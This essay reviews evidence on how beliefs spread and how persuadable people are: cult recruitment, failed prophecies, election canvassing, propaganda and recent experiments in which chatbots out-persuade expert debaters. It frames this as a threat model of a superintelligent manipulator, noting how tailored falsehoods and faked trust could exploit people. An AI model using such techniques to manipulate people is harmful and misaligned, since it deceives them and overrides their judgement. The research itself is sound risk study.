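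A later study avoided most of the trouble with memory by testing people before they knew whether they would join. Marc Galanter gave psychological tests to people attending a 21-day series of Unification workshops in the United States and reported the results in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). After the first two days, 71 percent dropped out, and 9 percent eventually joined. The joiners did not accept the church's teaching more, or feel closer to the group, than people who had stayed nearly as long and then left, but they had weaker ties to people outside the group.

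That is what Lofland and Stark would predict, though Galanter followed only 104 people, so about nine of them joined. The teaching may also have played a part, because the people who stayed beyond the first weekend accepted more of it than those who left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, argues that researchers have often ignored the appeal of Moon's theology, which drew a considerable number of young people and may have mattered to most of them.

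### Barker's workshops and the idea of brainwashing

By the late 1970s many people believed that the "Moonies" brainwashed their recruits, using techniques that almost nobody could resist or recover from. The *Daily Mail* ran a story headed "They took my son away and then raped his mind", and won the libel case over it (Sexton, 1984, *Tuna-fishing Messiah*). Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the faith.

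Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, became curious when she met a member called Matthew, who had a good history degree from Cambridge and now handed out tracts and sold flowers in the street. She obtained a list of the British membership, interviewed a random sample for eight hours or more each, and lived for days or weeks in the church's centres. She also followed more than a thousand people who in 1979 attended the residential workshops near London where the brainwashing supposedly happened (Barker, 2011, *Stepping out of the ivory tower*).

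Ninety percent of the people who attended did not join. Most of those who did join left voluntarily within two years, by which time fewer than 4 percent of attendees were still members. Barker concluded that the techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

People who agree to spend a weekend with a religious movement are presumably more open to it than most, so the failure rate in the general public must have been higher. Wikipedia's article *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a Unification centre were members two years later. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, listeners rang in to complain, because they had seen so many in the shopping streets. A few people who hand out leaflets all day are easily noticed, and high turnover meant that many families had known a member at some time.

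Critics of the church have replied that 4 percent is a remarkably high recruitment rate for one workshop. About 1 percent of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and those who did went home to their jobs and families, while Moon's recruits became full-time missionaries. This is a fair point, but it compares people who gave up a weekend with people who sat in a stadium for an evening. A brainwashing technique should also work on people who didn't volunteer.

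A low average could still hide a strong effect on a few people, just as a drug that cures one patient in ten may do nothing for the other nine. Barker's figures rule out a method that works on everyone, but not one that works on an unusual minority. It is hard to say who that minority would be, and Barker (1986) reports in *Religious Movements* that psychological tests gave little support to the idea that converts were abnormally weak. The figures also don't show that recruitment was honest, since recruiters may have used deception that most people saw through. Some of the church's Californian recruiters had a reputation for more systematic methods than the British ones.

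Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members. Barker points out that those who believed in brainwashing rarely studied current members and relied especially on people whom deprogrammers had extracted. These people condemned their old movements much more than people who had left on their own. A deprogrammed person has spent days with people who insist that he was brainwashed, and believing this also relieves him and his parents of any blame. Barker thinks that neither total outside control nor completely free choice was likely to explain membership by itself.

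### Upbringing

Most religious people inherit their religion from their parents rather than converting to it. Most would have a different religion if they had grown up in another country. Children who trust their parents about hot stoves and busy roads will usually trust them about God too.

Studies suggest that twins who grow up together are similarly religious in childhood and adolescence largely because they share a home, but that in adulthood the shared home matters less and genetic differences matter more. These studies rest on assumptions that critics dispute, such as that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. They also measure how devout people are more than which religion they follow, and people do not genetically inherit a specific religion such as Lutheranism.

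A religious upbringing does not always produce lasting members. Members of the Unification Church regarded their children as free from original sin and had strong reasons to raise them carefully, yet Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort born into the movement left it. Parents seem to pass on a religion more easily when neighbours, schools and public holidays support it, as they do for a Catholic child in a Catholic town, whereas a small movement has to provide that support itself.

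### Stark's arithmetic

Early Christianity seems to need a special explanation more than almost any other movement. It began with a handful of followers of an executed preacher and became the religion of the Roman Empire. Rodney Stark, who had watched the recruiters Lofland studied in California make friends one at a time, asked how fast Christianity would have had to grow.

Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40 percent a decade. Over the 31 decades to 350, that gives 1,000 × 1.4³¹, or about 34 million Christians, which is more than half the Roman Empire's population if it was 60 million. The growth rate is about 3.4 percent a year, so a congregation of 100 would need a net gain of three or four members a year. Stark noted that the Mormons had grown at a similar rate over their first century.

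The result depends heavily on the rate, as the table shows.

| Year | Growing 30% a decade | Growing 40% a decade | Growing 50% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 7,500 | 11,400 |
| 200 | 67,000 | 218,000 | 657,000 |
| 300 | 917,000 | 6.3 million | 38 million |
| 350 | 3.4 million | 34 million | 288 million |

At 30 percent a decade, Christians would have remained a small minority in 350, and at 50 percent there would have been several times as many Christians as people in the empire. Stark chose 40 percent because it connects an estimate for the year 40 to an estimate for 350, and nobody counted Christians in either year. We therefore can't use the calculation to work out how many Christians there were in, say, 200, or why they joined. Births, marriages and miracles would produce the same curve as friendships if they added the same number of people.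 Almost three quarters of the Christians on the curve in 350 had joined since 312, when the emperor Constantine began to favour the church, so the state helped the later growth.

Steady growth can make a small religion very large without any extraordinary method of persuasion. For early Christianity, a modest advantage in making and keeping members, sustained for three centuries, would have been enough. This growth looked unimpressive for most of that time, since after 160 years fewer than one person in 250 was a Christian.

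The spread of religions is poor evidence that anyone has ever been able to produce beliefs at will, as premise 4 of the argument about superintelligence requires. But a patient persuader who could form a great many personal ties could change what a society believes without that ability.

### Ideology as identity and as an answer to uncertainty

Political beliefs spread through families and friends too. Kahan argued that people misread data about gun control because agreeing with their friends matters more to ordinary voters than being right. If so, people need to learn their side's position before they can form their own.

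Geoffrey Cohen tested this by showing American students a generous or a strict welfare policy and telling them which party supported it. Liberal students backed even the strict policy when they believed that Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed even the generous one when they believed that Republicans did. Most denied that the parties had influenced them. The usual criticism is that following a party can be sensible, because a busy person who shares its values may reasonably assume that its politicians have studied the policy. When other researchers gave people more detail about a policy, the detail often influenced them more and the party less.

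Another theory is that ideologies attract people because they reduce uncertainty. They offer an explanation of who is to blame for people's troubles and what would fix them, which may be a comfort after a war or an economic crash. John Jost and his colleagues combined many studies and found that people who dislike uncertainty and feel threatened tend to be more conservative. Critics objected that this might be true only in particular countries. In parts of formerly communist Eastern Europe, people with a strong need for security leaned to the economic left, which was more familiar there. So the need may be fairly general, even if it doesn't favour the same ideology everywhere. Most of these studies also show only correlations, and feeling threatened could be a result of following an ideology that constantly warns of enemies.

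One might expect the need for certainty to make people hold their beliefs most firmly when events contradict them. For nearly seventy years, the standard evidence for this was *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about a group that believed in flying saucers.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. Spacecraft would rescue her followers before it came. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group undercover, along with several paid observers. Neither the spacecraft nor the flood arrived. Early on the 21st, Martin said she had received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

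*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that a group of believers became surer of their beliefs after a prophecy failed, and began to seek converts although they had previously avoided publicity. The book explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the prophecy was true after all, which is easier if other people agree with him. The book suggested that the same process might explain how Christianity survived the crucifixion.

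In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which, according to the history site Bunk, the University of Michigan unsealed in early 2025. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

Much of Kelly's case concerns what the group did before the flood was due. It was already recruiting then, so it cannot show that disappointment makes people recruit. Martin's most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife Lillian. The book says that Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers and that none of them printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. The notes also describe Laughead and others trying hard to persuade five visiting teenagers, telling them that they were among the 144,000 whom the spacemen would save.

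The researchers also took part in the events they were studying. Martin's followers thought Riecken was a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the spacecraft failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and went outside. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead's reply included the words "I can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what believers do when left to themselves. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group.

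Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a spacecraft to pick her up physically. She went on to teach as Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers published. Researchers who looked for the effect in other groups, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found that a failed prophecy reduced recruitment or conviction.

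Some scholars had continued to believe that most groups survive such failures. Kelly thinks they were misled because a sect that collapses within a week leaves nobody to interview. He reports that of the five supposed survivors in one well-known review, two had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and he could not establish what happened to another.

Kelly has strong evidence that the researchers interfered and that the prophecy had no lasting followers. His claim that belief died depends on which beliefs count. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space and later travelled to Latin America to study them. Kelly sets these beliefs aside because the group's members held them before they met Martin, and because the failed prophecy did not oblige anyone to give them up, just as a failed date for the Second Coming would not oblige anyone to give up Christianity.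 The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the three leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Laughead also suggested that perhaps it was the believers' spirits that had been lifted, which is the kind of reinterpretation the theory predicts, though he made no effort to spread it.

The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), Cindy Harmon-Jones and her co-author point to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians read an article claiming to show that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed it expressed stronger faith in his divinity afterwards. But participants weren't assigned to believe the article, so those who did may already have differed from the other readers.

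The experimental evidence for cognitive dissonance theory is also mixed. In 2024 a large replication in many laboratories asked students to write essays arguing for higher tuition fees. Writing the essay made students more favourable to higher fees, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a larger shift among students who were given a free choice about writing, and their shift was no larger. The theory's defenders answer that the students without a choice felt fairly free anyway. A commenter on the forum thread *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suggested that Kelly's best example of the effect is Festinger's own team, who won converts to their prediction after it had failed.

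So people do sometimes defend a belief harder after seeing evidence against it, but this is rarer and shorter-lived than the book made it seem. A belief lasts more easily if it isn't tied to a date. Martin's prediction of a flood could be proved wrong on a particular Tuesday, but nothing that happens on a single day could refute the idea that wise beings are watching over us.

### Does explaining a belief refute it?

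None of this research can show by itself that a religion is false. Festinger grew up in "a thoroughly atheistic home", where his father pointed out the inconsistencies in religion from his early childhood. That upbringing probably explains his atheism about as well as a Catholic upbringing explains someone's Catholicism, but it doesn't make atheism false. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. A belief can come from an unreliable source and still be true, as when a fortune-teller happens to tell a woman the right time for her train.

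A more careful debunker argues only that the explanation removes a reason for believing. Suppose that people in some society would be 80 percent likely to believe in a god whether or not he existed, because the same habits of mind and the same sacrifices would lead them to it. By Bayes' rule, their belief should not change an observer's opinion about whether he exists. If the likelihood of belief were 90 percent with a god and 60 percent without one, an observer who began at even odds should become 60 percent confident that he exists. People's holding a belief supports it only if they would have been less likely to hold it had it been false.

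The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replies that nobody can settle this without first settling whether God exists. If God exists and wants people to know him, he probably gave them a natural tendency to believe, and this may be the tendency psychologists have found. A belief that comes from faculties working as their maker intended can then be knowledge without any supporting argument, much as we trust our memory of breakfast without proving that memory is reliable. If there is no God, the tendency probably has some other origin and the belief is probably not knowledge. An objector therefore has to argue that belief in God is false, not just that it is unreasonable whether or not it is true.

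The debunker's best answer is that the same faculties have produced belief in Zeus, ancestral ghosts and several incompatible accounts of a single God. If ten thermometers in one room give ten different readings, we shouldn't rely on any of them until we know which one works. Plantinga holds that sin has damaged the faculty, which would explain why so many people go wrong. But a Muslim or a Hindu could equally defend their own tradition by saying that the damage lies elsewhere, so the reply won't help someone choose among them. This would not trouble Plantinga, because he is defending believers' right to keep believing and does not offer the reply as a proof for outsiders.

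Believers may also have other reasons, such as historical testimony or arguments from the order of the universe, which a debunker has to answer separately. The debunker's argument is strongest against someone whose only reason is that the belief seems obvious to him and to everyone he knows.

Friendship, sacrifice and upbringing have each helped to produce beliefs that contradict one another, so they can produce false beliefs as well as true ones. Both Plantinga and the debunker can accept this, so Premise 2 does not depend on which of them is right.

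## How easy is it to change what people believe?

Friendship and upbringing change beliefs slowly, a few people at a time. Governments, parties and advertisers have spent enormous sums trying to do it faster. If human belief had weaknesses that were easy to exploit, we might expect them to have found some by now, but many researchers think their efforts mostly fail. This suggests that people are more stubborn than gullible, which is the most serious objection to premise 2.

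### Epistemic vigilance

Other people can tell us things we could never find out alone, but they can also lie to us. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans therefore have mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them. If listeners believed everything, speakers would often gain by lying, and listening would soon stop being useful. People still listen to each other, so they must be reasonably good at deciding whom and what to believe.

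Sperber and colleagues compare trusting what people say to walking down a crowded street. We don't expect strangers to bump into us, but we unconsciously keep track of where they are going, and we pay more attention if one seems drunk or aggressive. Similarly, we can trust most of what people say because we are ready to notice when something is wrong.

Some of the checks are on the speaker. A good informant has to know the subject and be honest with this particular listener, so a man may trust his dealer's knowledge of Japanese prints but doubt what she says about one she is selling him. By the age of three, children prefer to learn from people who have been right before. Other checks are on what the speaker says. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and a friend tells you he is 22. Doctors finish training later than that, so you have to doubt either your friend or your belief about Gil.

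The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if they make the effort. He showed people statements about made-up words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. When he distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

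The ways people check what they're told are unreliable, though. Even when the liar is three years old or the listener has been trained, people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. They also form an impression of whether a face is trustworthy within a tenth of a second. Because listeners check a claim mainly against what they already believe, they are likely to accept a falsehood that fits their beliefs and may reject a truth that doesn't.

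Vigilance works worst on beliefs that spread through a whole society. If ten neighbours repeat a rumour they all heard from the same man, a listener may mistake them for ten independent sources. When a guru with a great reputation says things that make no sense to his followers, they may assume he understands what he is saying better than they do. Sperber and colleagues accept that vigilance does not stop "empty creeds" from taking over whole populations.

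So people's vigilance doesn't refute premise 2. A persuader who knows what listeners check for can try to supply it, and one who seems kind and competent and tells falsehoods that fit what people already think would pass most of the checks. But this is much harder than just saying something and having people believe it.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that mass persuasion is very difficult for religious leaders, politicians and advertisers, according to the introduction to his interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their views or plans. According to a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a persuader needs sound arguments, evident expertise and "long-established, carefully maintained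 trust" to overcome this.

Research on advertising gives him some support. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) describes tests in the 1960s in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch's sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less. The firm then cut its advertising in most places. Reviews of later experiments concluded that a large share of advertisements had no detectable effect, although many of the experiments were not properly randomized.

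An obvious objection to Mercier is that people believe very strange things. He answers that they hold many of these beliefs without acting on them. According to the Pizzagate rumour of 2016, for example, powerful Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Someone who took this as seriously as a fire in his own house would surely call the police or try to rescue the children. One man did go there with a rifle, but most believers did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review online. Mercier thinks such stories mostly appeal to people who already hate the politicians concerned, and give them a way to express that hatred.

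This is a plausible account of Pizzagate, but some people do act on strange beliefs. Aum's members signed over their property, and its chemists made nerve gas. Half-belief may also be enough for a persuader who only wants people to vote for him, or to do nothing while he takes power.

Traditions of Conflict agrees that people resist new ideas, but says that Mercier underestimates self-interested manipulation and deception. Someone could fake everything that Mercier says persuasion requires. A swindler can build long-established trust, for example, by befriending a widow for a year before he offers her a worthless investment. Mercier's requirements make fraud slow and laborious for a human, who can befriend only a few people at a time.

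### Campaigns in American elections

American election campaigns are a good test of mass persuasion because they have plenty of money and researchers can randomize which voters the campaigns contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies of letters, phone calls, advertisements and visits. The table shows the average effect on support for the campaign's side in percentage points, with the range compatible with the data.

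| Type of contact | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means a campaign near a general election persuades about one voter for every 800 it contacts. On the most optimistic reading, it persuades about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate is zero.

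Few earlier studies had measured the effect of conversations precisely, so the two researchers ran nine more with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first joined what looked like a general opinion survey. Canvassers then gave some of them the campaign's message and talked to others about something else, so the researchers could compare people in both groups who had opened the door. With these studies included, personal contact in the last two months before an election had an average effect of 0.58 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

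The canvassers could persuade voters. In a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they increased support for their candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio, they won voters over to the Democratic Senate candidate in late August, but the effect had gone by election day. The effect of a television campaign for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, disappeared within a week.

Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters in a general election rely on party labels, which a conversation on the doorstep rarely outweighs. Primaries and ballot measures have no such labels, and persuasion seems to have larger effects there, although the estimate for primaries is too uncertain to be sure. This explanation fits the evidence that people interpret data in their party's favour, but it also means that the estimate of zero effect in general elections applies to a kind of belief that is unusually hard to change.

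The experiments also measured only the effect of one more contact on voters already in the middle of a campaign, who had probably heard the main arguments from the news. They didn't measure what effect those arguments had already had, or whether a candidate would gain by changing her policies.

People seem easier to persuade on political issues. Coppock (2019) argues in a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone responds to persuasive information by changing their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, partisans do respond to evidence that their opponents find convincing. But a conservative and a liberal who both move a little towards a policy can still be far apart afterwards.

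In the campaign studies, the organisation used early experiments to find out which kinds of voter responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. That comparison was not randomized, and the method did not work in every election. Still, the result suggests that even when the average effect is low, a persuader can use trial and error to find the few people who are persuadable, without understanding why they respond.

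### Conversations with lasting effects

Kalla and Broockman also produced the best evidence that a short conversation can change someone's attitude for months. In 2016 they published an experiment in Miami on "deep canvassing", in which canvassers spent about ten minutes talking to voters about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same, but did not recite arguments. The voters' attitudes became more favourable, and the change lasted at least three months.

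An earlier study had reported even stronger effects from this method, but its data were fabricated, and Broockman and Kalla were among those who exposed it. Their later experiments, which also covered immigration, again found lasting effects, though fairly modest ones. The effect disappeared when canvassers only gave arguments and left out the exchange of personal stories.

Deep canvassing draws on memories and principles people already have. A voter who remembers being bullied at school, and thinks it was wrong, can see for himself that the same principle applies to someone else. It is unclear whether the method would work for a conclusion that didn't follow from anything he believed. But a skilled persuader could probably connect a great many conclusions, including false ones, to some memory or principle.

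### Propaganda in Rwanda and Nazi Germany

Governments and armed movements have controlled what people hear far more than any American campaign has. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the popular radio station RTLM called for the killing of the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages that could not. Reception depended partly on the hills between a village and the transmitters. The paper attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or about 10 percent of the violence, to the broadcasts.

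The radio station may have had this terrible effect without changing what people believed. In an earlier version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott proposed that broadcasts can also help people coordinate. A man who already wants to attack his neighbours may hold back until he knows that others will join him, and he can learn this from a station that everyone listens to. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in nearby villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. It probably came from contact between people, since the researcher measured it separately from radio reception.

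The political scientist Scott Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only because of the wider violence. Comparing villages can't disprove this, according to a post on the political science site Good Authority. All the villages were in a country at war, where the authorities were organising massacres, so nobody knows what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years and controlled its schools. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. Those who grew up under the regime were much more anti-Semitic than those born later. They were also much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier, so old age can't explain the difference. The share with extreme views was two to three times as high as in the whole population. The effect had lasted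 for half a century after the regime fell, even though the country had publicly rejected Nazi ideas.

Mercier counts Nazi propaganda among the failures of mass persuasion. This can be reconciled with Voigtländer and Voth's evidence that Nazi indoctrination had lasting effects, because they think most of the effect probably came from schooling, not radio or cinema. People who were already adults when Hitler came to power also heard the speeches and saw the films, but were less affected in the long run. The indoctrination seems to have worked through years of teaching by trusted adults, aimed at children who knew little else.

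Nazi indoctrination increased anti-Semitism most in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. The Forward quoted Voth as saying that indoctrination has to be "compatible to something people already believe". Maja Adena and her colleagues found a similar pattern for Nazi radio. It incited more hostility to Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but seems to have had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had been rare.

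Existing attitudes would therefore make it hard for a persuader to spread one new creed to everyone. But a persuader willing to tell different people different things can look for a prejudice or principle that each person already has and build on that.

### Measuring persuasion

It is hard to compare a radio station with a letter or a school, because they reach different numbers of people. Economists often use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow apply to studies of voters, shoppers and donors:

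f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is the treatment group, which researchers try to reach with a message, and C is the control group. The shares of each group that end up with the belief (or do what the message recommends) are yT and yC, and the shares that actually receive the message are eT and eC. The share who would have held the belief without any message is y0. The result, f, is the share of people who become convinced among those who receive the message and did not already agree.

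Suppose that 50 percent of one town and 10 percent of a similar town see a film arguing that a new dam is safe. Afterwards, 33 percent of the first town and 30 percent of the second believe it is safe. If about 30 percent would have believed this without the film, the persuasion rate is 0.03 / 0.40 × 1 / 0.70, or about 11 percent.

The film raised the share of people who thought the dam was safe by 3 percentage points, and it persuaded 11 percent of the viewers who did not already think so. If each town has 1,000 people, the first town has 400 more viewers than the second, about 280 of whom did not already think the dam was safe. The first town also has 30 more people who think the dam is safe, which is 3 percent of 1,000 and about 11 percent of 280. A politician who wants to know whether the film will win a referendum needs the 3-point figure, while the 11 percent figure measures how convincing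 the film is to a sceptic who watches it.

y0 is slightly below 30 percent, because a few people in the second town saw the film and some of them believed it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's exact method gives 29.25 percent, which hardly changes the answer. A bigger problem is that the viewers may not be typical. If 350 of the 400 extra viewers had been sceptics, instead of 280, the true persuasion rate would be under 9 percent. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual formula often overstates how many people a message persuades.

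The table gives some of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's results for voting. They adjust the formula when the outcome is a share of the vote, so the first three rates are lower than the unadjusted formula would give.

| Message | Support with message | Support without | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News on cable, United States, 2000 | 56.4% | 56.0% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
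| Anti-Putin television, Russia, 1999 | 17.0% | 10.7% | 47.0% | 7.7% |
| Free *Washington Post* for ten weeks, 2005 | 67.2% | 56.0% | 94.0% | 19.5% |
| Unsurprising newspaper endorsement, 2000 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement, 2000 | 55.1% | 52.0% | 100% | 6.5% |

Fox News moved the Republican vote by less than half a percentage point, but few extra people watched it, so its effect on those who did may have been considerable. Both endorsements were of Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president. Readers seem to have given more weight to the one they didn't expect, as we would predict if they check a speaker's motives.

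At a rate of 11 percent, about nine in ten sceptical viewers remain sceptical. Showing them the film again would probably convince a smaller share, because those who remain sceptical after seeing it are probably harder to convince than the original audience. If every showing convinced 11 percent of the remaining sceptics, ten showings would convince about two thirds of them, but the actual total would probably be lower. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate is an average that depends on the message and the audience, and shouldn't be treated as a constant.

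### Warning people in advance

People may also become harder to persuade if someone warns them beforehand. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination. He found that a strong attack could quite easily shake beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People resisted the strong attack better if they had first read a weak version of it and a reply. McGuire's result suggests that some beliefs seem firm only because nobody has ever argued against them.

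Later researchers have tried to protect people against manipulation techniques instead of particular claims. In the online game *Bad News*, players pretend to spread disinformation and learn tricks such as impersonating experts and stirring up anger. After playing, they rate misleading posts as less reliable than they did before. Short videos shown as YouTube advertisements also improved viewers' recognition of such tricks, but only by about 5 percentage points.

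The game's protection fades. Rakoen Maertens and his colleagues found that it lasted at least three months when they kept testing people, presumably because the tests reminded them of what they had learned. Without regular tests, much of it was gone within two months, so people would probably need periodic refreshers.

Some critics doubt that the games improve judgement at all. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several experiments and concluded that players mostly became more suspicious of everything, including true news. Inoculation can also protect false beliefs, as when a sect leader warns followers about outsiders. And warnings about known tricks don't protect people from tricks nobody has discovered yet.

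### Brief contacts and human persuaders

Most of the experiments tested a letter, an advertisement or a few minutes of conversation on a doorstep. The larger effects came from longer contact, such as receiving a newspaper for ten weeks or attending school for years, but researchers can rarely randomize anything that long. They know much less about what a persuader could do by talking to the same person every day for a year. The workshops Barker studied lasted for days and still failed to recruit most people who attended, though the recruiters used the same few methods on everyone.

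Every persuader in these studies was also human. A canvasser gets tired, knows little about each stranger, and has to follow roughly the same script at each house. Human campaigns could test only a few messages at a time, so we can't tell from their failure whether a much more persuasive message exists. If most resistance comes from loyalty to friends and party, or from good reasons to distrust strangers, better wording may make little difference.

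## How well do AI systems persuade people in experiments?

Chatbots can hold a separate conversation with every person they try to persuade, and they don't get tired. Researchers have had them argue with tens of thousands of people about politics, money, health and conspiracy theories, usually in text conversations lasting a few minutes. The results bear on premise 4, that a system which understood people could produce beliefs in them at will. They also help show whether an AI's persuasiveness comes from understanding people, because researchers can change the information it has about someone, or how it argues, and measure how much more or less persuasive it becomes.

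### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first experiment, participants recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then paired each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without saying which. The two exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the proposal again.

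A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. People's answers can drift between two ratings or change after any friendly conversation, so the researchers measured persuasion by subtracting the control group's change from the persuasion group's. If agreement rose from 45 to 60 after a persuasive conversation and from 45 to 47 after a neutral one, the effect would be 13 percentage points.

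Most of the human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters earned more for each conversation that went well, and the top one won £1,000. They included four world champions and chose the proposals they expected to argue best. Some of the persuaders were the best performers in a tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. The canvassers, who took part in a later experiment, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

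| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

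The AI moved people by about 13 points on average, whichever group of human persuaders it was competing with. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Some of those who switched may have moved only from 45 to 55 points.

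Even random members of the public moved opinions by nearly 5 points, far more than canvassers achieve near an American general election. The setting therefore seems to help any persuader, because the listeners had agreed to a conversation and gave their opinions as soon as it ended. The AI's lead over humans in the same setting is more informative than the total change in opinion it produced.

### Making the AI write like a human

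The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. It also showed them how much each of their old conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more factual claims. They were 1 point more persuasive than before, a difference that could be due to chance.

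Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made much more difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, those systems' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

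Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when it could write freely, and about 12 when it could not. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so the AI's advantage did not come from length alone.

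People's opinions of the slower AI fit this explanation. They rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

The evidence that claims themselves persuade people is partly indirect. The handicap changed the length, speed and content of messages at the same time, and nobody randomly assigned the human persuaders to use more or fewer facts. A debater who knows more facts may also be better at choosing among them.

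### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier, larger project tested the role of information more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the personal data it had on each participant.

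| Change | Added persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

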